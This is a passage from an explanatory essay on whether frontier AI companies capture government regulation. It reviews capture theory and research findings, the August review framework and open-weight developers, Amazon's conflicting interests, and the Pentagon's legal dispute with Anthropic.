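A log of private contacts would record that a company had spoken to officials, but not whether it had turned the government's policy to its own advantage. Private dealing also carries the opposite risk, that officials will use their influence to reward friends or punish critics.

### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) summarises his account as the claim that established companies support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep new competitors out. For example, a large AI developer might welcome a long government review if a start-up could not afford to wait for one.

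Carpenter and Moss (2013), two Harvard professors, set a stricter test. Their definition appears in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* and requires regulation to move away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". It also has to do so consistently or repeatedly. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore show:

- what the public interest was
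- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, more than once
- that the industry meant this to happen and acted to bring it about.

Regulatory capture does not include bad policies that officials adopt through their own mistakes, or policies that a company lobbies for and that turn out to be good for the public.

The public interest is often the hardest part of a capture claim to establish. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the answers included 14 different goals. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that capture ranges from weak to strong, and that one can look for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed. The second suggestion is of limited use for frontier AI, because Congress has passed no law on the release of models. The executive order of 2 June 2026 states some aims, but critics suspect the administration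 that issued it of being too close to the companies.

In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter say the old picture of powerful companies buying barriers to entry is increasingly hard to reconcile with how regulation works today. An industry can also capture a regulator by keeping its rules weak or unenforced.

### How private dealing can lead to capture

Officials who negotiate over a new model get much of their information about it from its developer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance consult experts, and that AI experts often work for dominant companies with a stake in the result. In the summer of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington, and Anthropic promised computing power for the government's tests. The government's small testing centre needed the help, but a company that helps design a test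 also has some influence over what counts as passing it.

Officials may also come to share the companies' outlook without anyone misleading them. In seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts worried about the status of industry figures. One thought that politicians adopted executives' views partly because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". An official who talks mainly to frontier developers could easily absorb their ideas about which risks matter.

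Staff movement between government and AI developers creates a more personal interest. An official who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to anger it, and a former official knows whom in government to contact. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU AI Act. The experts disagreed about how serious the problem was in the United States in early 2024, but several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

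Companies that attend a private meeting can also propose their own practices as the standard for everyone, and competitors who aren't there can't object. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, since they would spend nothing extra while their competitors had to catch up.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the libertarian think tank Mercatus Center, raised a similar concern when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first testing agreements with the US government. He told GZERO Media (2024) that the public did not know how much access the government would get or whether it could ask the companies to delay a release. Officials asked for such a delay less than two years later.

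### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steered officials towards some problems and away from others. In 13 they named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and in nine they said companies withheld or selected information. Most experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews covered attempts to use policy against competitors.

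These are the impressions of a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and they predate the 2026 requests. Wei and colleagues warn that alleging capture can be premature while people are still arguing over the rules.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and identifies 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing law. The paper calls on the public to treat the situation as an emergency.

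The count is a weak guide to how much capture occurs. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure this, and journalists can report only the private dealings they learn about. Some of the examples would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. For instance, a company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily changed how anyone regulates it.

In contrast to informal pressure, public rulemaking in the United States lets anyone comment on a proposed federal rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This runs against the concern that companies might overwhelm officials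 with technical material.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone provide little support for the fear of capture through information. However, they measured what people sent to officials, not whose advice officials followed, and some earlier research finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Their results still suggest that officials may lose access to research by working privately. When officials discuss a jailbreak only with the model's developer, the groups that cited the most research in public comments cannot contribute.

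### Smaller and open-weight developers

The August framework is critics' best evidence of unequal access. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and a few other large companies attended the White House briefing. Stan reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from these conversations. More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, later asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says.

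Open-weight developers had some representation, because Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models, were at the briefing. But a company with Meta's resources doesn't necessarily share the interests of a start-up whose only product is an open-weight model.

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which could help or hurt their developers. It could help by sparing them a review for which closed developers may have to wait up to 30 days. At the pace of OpenAI's autumn releases, 30 days would be about 40% of the time between models. Nolan notes that companies trying to catch up with the leaders could benefit from fewer regulatory obstacles.

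On the other reading, open-weight developers have lost a chance to win official approval. A bank choosing an AI model may prefer one the government has examined, even if the government insists its review isn't an approval. Insurers or public buyers could later ask for a federal review, and a developer whose model didn't qualify for one would lose the sale.

Both effects could occur at once, since a hobbyist may care only about getting the newest model while a hospital cares more about the review. Sales figures and purchasing rules would show which effect was larger. If large customers started requiring a federal review, the exclusion would look much more like a barrier to entry.

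The public evidence does not show that the framework meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Leaving out open-weight models may well work against the public interest, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. But officials had a practical reason to leave them out, since Chinese developers would probably not have taken part. No public record shows that a closed developer asked for the exclusion, and it is closed developers that have to wait for a review. One framework also can't establish the repeated pattern that the test requires.

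Smaller companies may find it harder to refuse if officials make requests of them. *Jawboning Little Tech*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that large companies can resist because they know officials personally and can pay for lawyers and publicity, while a start-up may have to agree. Few journalists would notice if a little-known company closed after an agency acted against it. a16z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in this argument, and it writes mainly about pressure on speech. The known requests of 2026 went to the largest developers, so smaller ones have so far had more reason to complain about being left out than about being pressured.

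### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon, whose report led to the export order against Fable 5, had several interests in the outcome. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Herrera and Nolan. It also sells Anthropic computing power through its cloud business, AWS, and develops its own AI models. As an original Glasswing partner, it had early access to Mythos.

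These interests conflict. If customers left Fable 5 for a rival, Amazon's own models might gain users, but its investment could lose value just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. AWS might also lose business if Anthropic needed less computing power. Amazon probably had more to lose than to gain from a long shutdown, so sabotage is an unlikely motive.

Andy Jassy's known behaviour is also consistent with an honest warning, since Amazon told Anthropic first and Jassy did not single out Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls, but they think he almost certainly knew about the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not disclose those discussions.

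A report from a company with a stake in the outcome can still be accurate, and officials should not ignore a competitor that finds a dangerous flaw. But they need to check the report independently and ask what the company stands to gain. At least five other companies contacted senior officials about Fable 5. Officials have not publicly named these companies, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them competed directly with Anthropic.

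### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Carpenter and Moss's test does not cover officials who use their power against a company for political reasons. Many people suspect officials did this to Anthropic in a dispute that began when the Pentagon demanded fewer safety restrictions.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War) told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not safe for either purpose and offered to help the department move to another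 supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government or the department's partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

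Any customer may insist on certain terms and buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses. The government went much further after Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

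The government's explanation was that it could not rely on Anthropic during a military operation. Emil Michael, an under-secretary, wrote in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour. He also cited an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, and complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

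Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She struck down the designation under one of the two laws, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

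A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic in its challenge under the other law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. The law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", according to the definition quoted in Lin's order. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority in Washington read the 2018 statute more broadly, to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working. On that reading, the government need not show a bad motive. Anthropic can't change an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the court thought the department would need new versions.

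The courts disagreed more directly about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court's majority found that they had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported regulation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that a restricted model would shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law covered deception and subversion, not a company that openly enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it disagreed with the secretary.

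On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

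While the September ruling stands, a developer that sells to the military has more reason to accept officials' requests, including requests about safety. The dispute also makes the June export order harder to interpret. Officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI that month, which fits the suspicion that they were punishing a critic. But the jailbreak and Anthropic's objections to the officials' request could also explain the difference. The government had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April, so it was not simply trying to drive the company out. Lin cited that cooperation as a reason to doubt that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

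There is even less evidence on whether officials favour their allies. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues. Outsiders don't know whether officials have asked xAI to delay or restrict a model, so they can't compare its treatment with Anthropic's.

### The charge that safety advocacy is a capture strategy

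In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, was objecting to the company's support for state and federal regulation. Investors and some AI researchers had been making similar charges since at least 2023. They argue, much as Stigler did, that rich companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules that only they can afford to follow.

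Anthropic argues publicly that the risks are real and that the rules should bind every frontier developer, including itself. It defends California's SB 53 as formalising what responsible developers already did. That does not fully answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can gain when its own practices become compulsory for competitors. But SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, not to the start-ups that Stigler's theory predicts it would burden.

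*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. One expert told Wei and colleagues that developers hardly need regulation to keep small rivals out, because billion-dollar training costs already do so. Another thought developers were not seeking such barriers because they had not yet made AI a commercial success. That explanation is out of date, since investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026.

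Sacks's charge also assumes that Anthropic has influence over the regulator. Anthropic has had little success in Washington, where the Trump administration restricted its products and Congress has not passed the rules it wanted, so this is at most attempted capture. The effects of any capture are more likely to appear in state law, but the more plausible complaint there is that industry pressure kept the rules weak, as most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared.

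Those who allege regulatory capture often have interests of their own, and lobbying against rules can be as much a capture strategy as lobbying for them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including a16z's. In 2023 the firm promised to support candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. It later joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others in backing a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

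### Telling capture from consultation

Officials have to talk to developers, so a meeting is not evidence of capture, and neither is a policy that a company likes. More specific records would help to identify capture.

| Question | Evidence of capture | Evidence of ordinary consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed a term, and why? | A company asked for it to gain an advantage, and officials adopted it despite warnings of harm to the public | Officials had already planned it, or disinterested experts supported it |
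| Who checked the facts? | Officials relied on the company's own tests | Government or outside testers repeated them |
| Who could object? | Only the companies that benefited saw a draft | Smaller rivals and outside groups saw it, and officials answered them |
| Who gained over time? | The same companies gained from several decisions, at the public's expense | Gains and losses varied with the risk |

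One way to check for political favouritism is to compare developers that had similar flaws and gave officials similar answers. Officials should treat them similarly. If their treatment varied with their donations or public criticism, that would be strong evidence of abuse, especially if it happened more than once. Close matches will be rare because there are so few frontier developers, so officials' messages from the time may be better evidence than the outcomes.

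Successive drafts of the August framework would be especially useful because they would show whether the limit to closed models was there before OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read the text, and what officials changed afterwards. The companies' written comments might also show whether they had asked for those changes and what reasons they gave.
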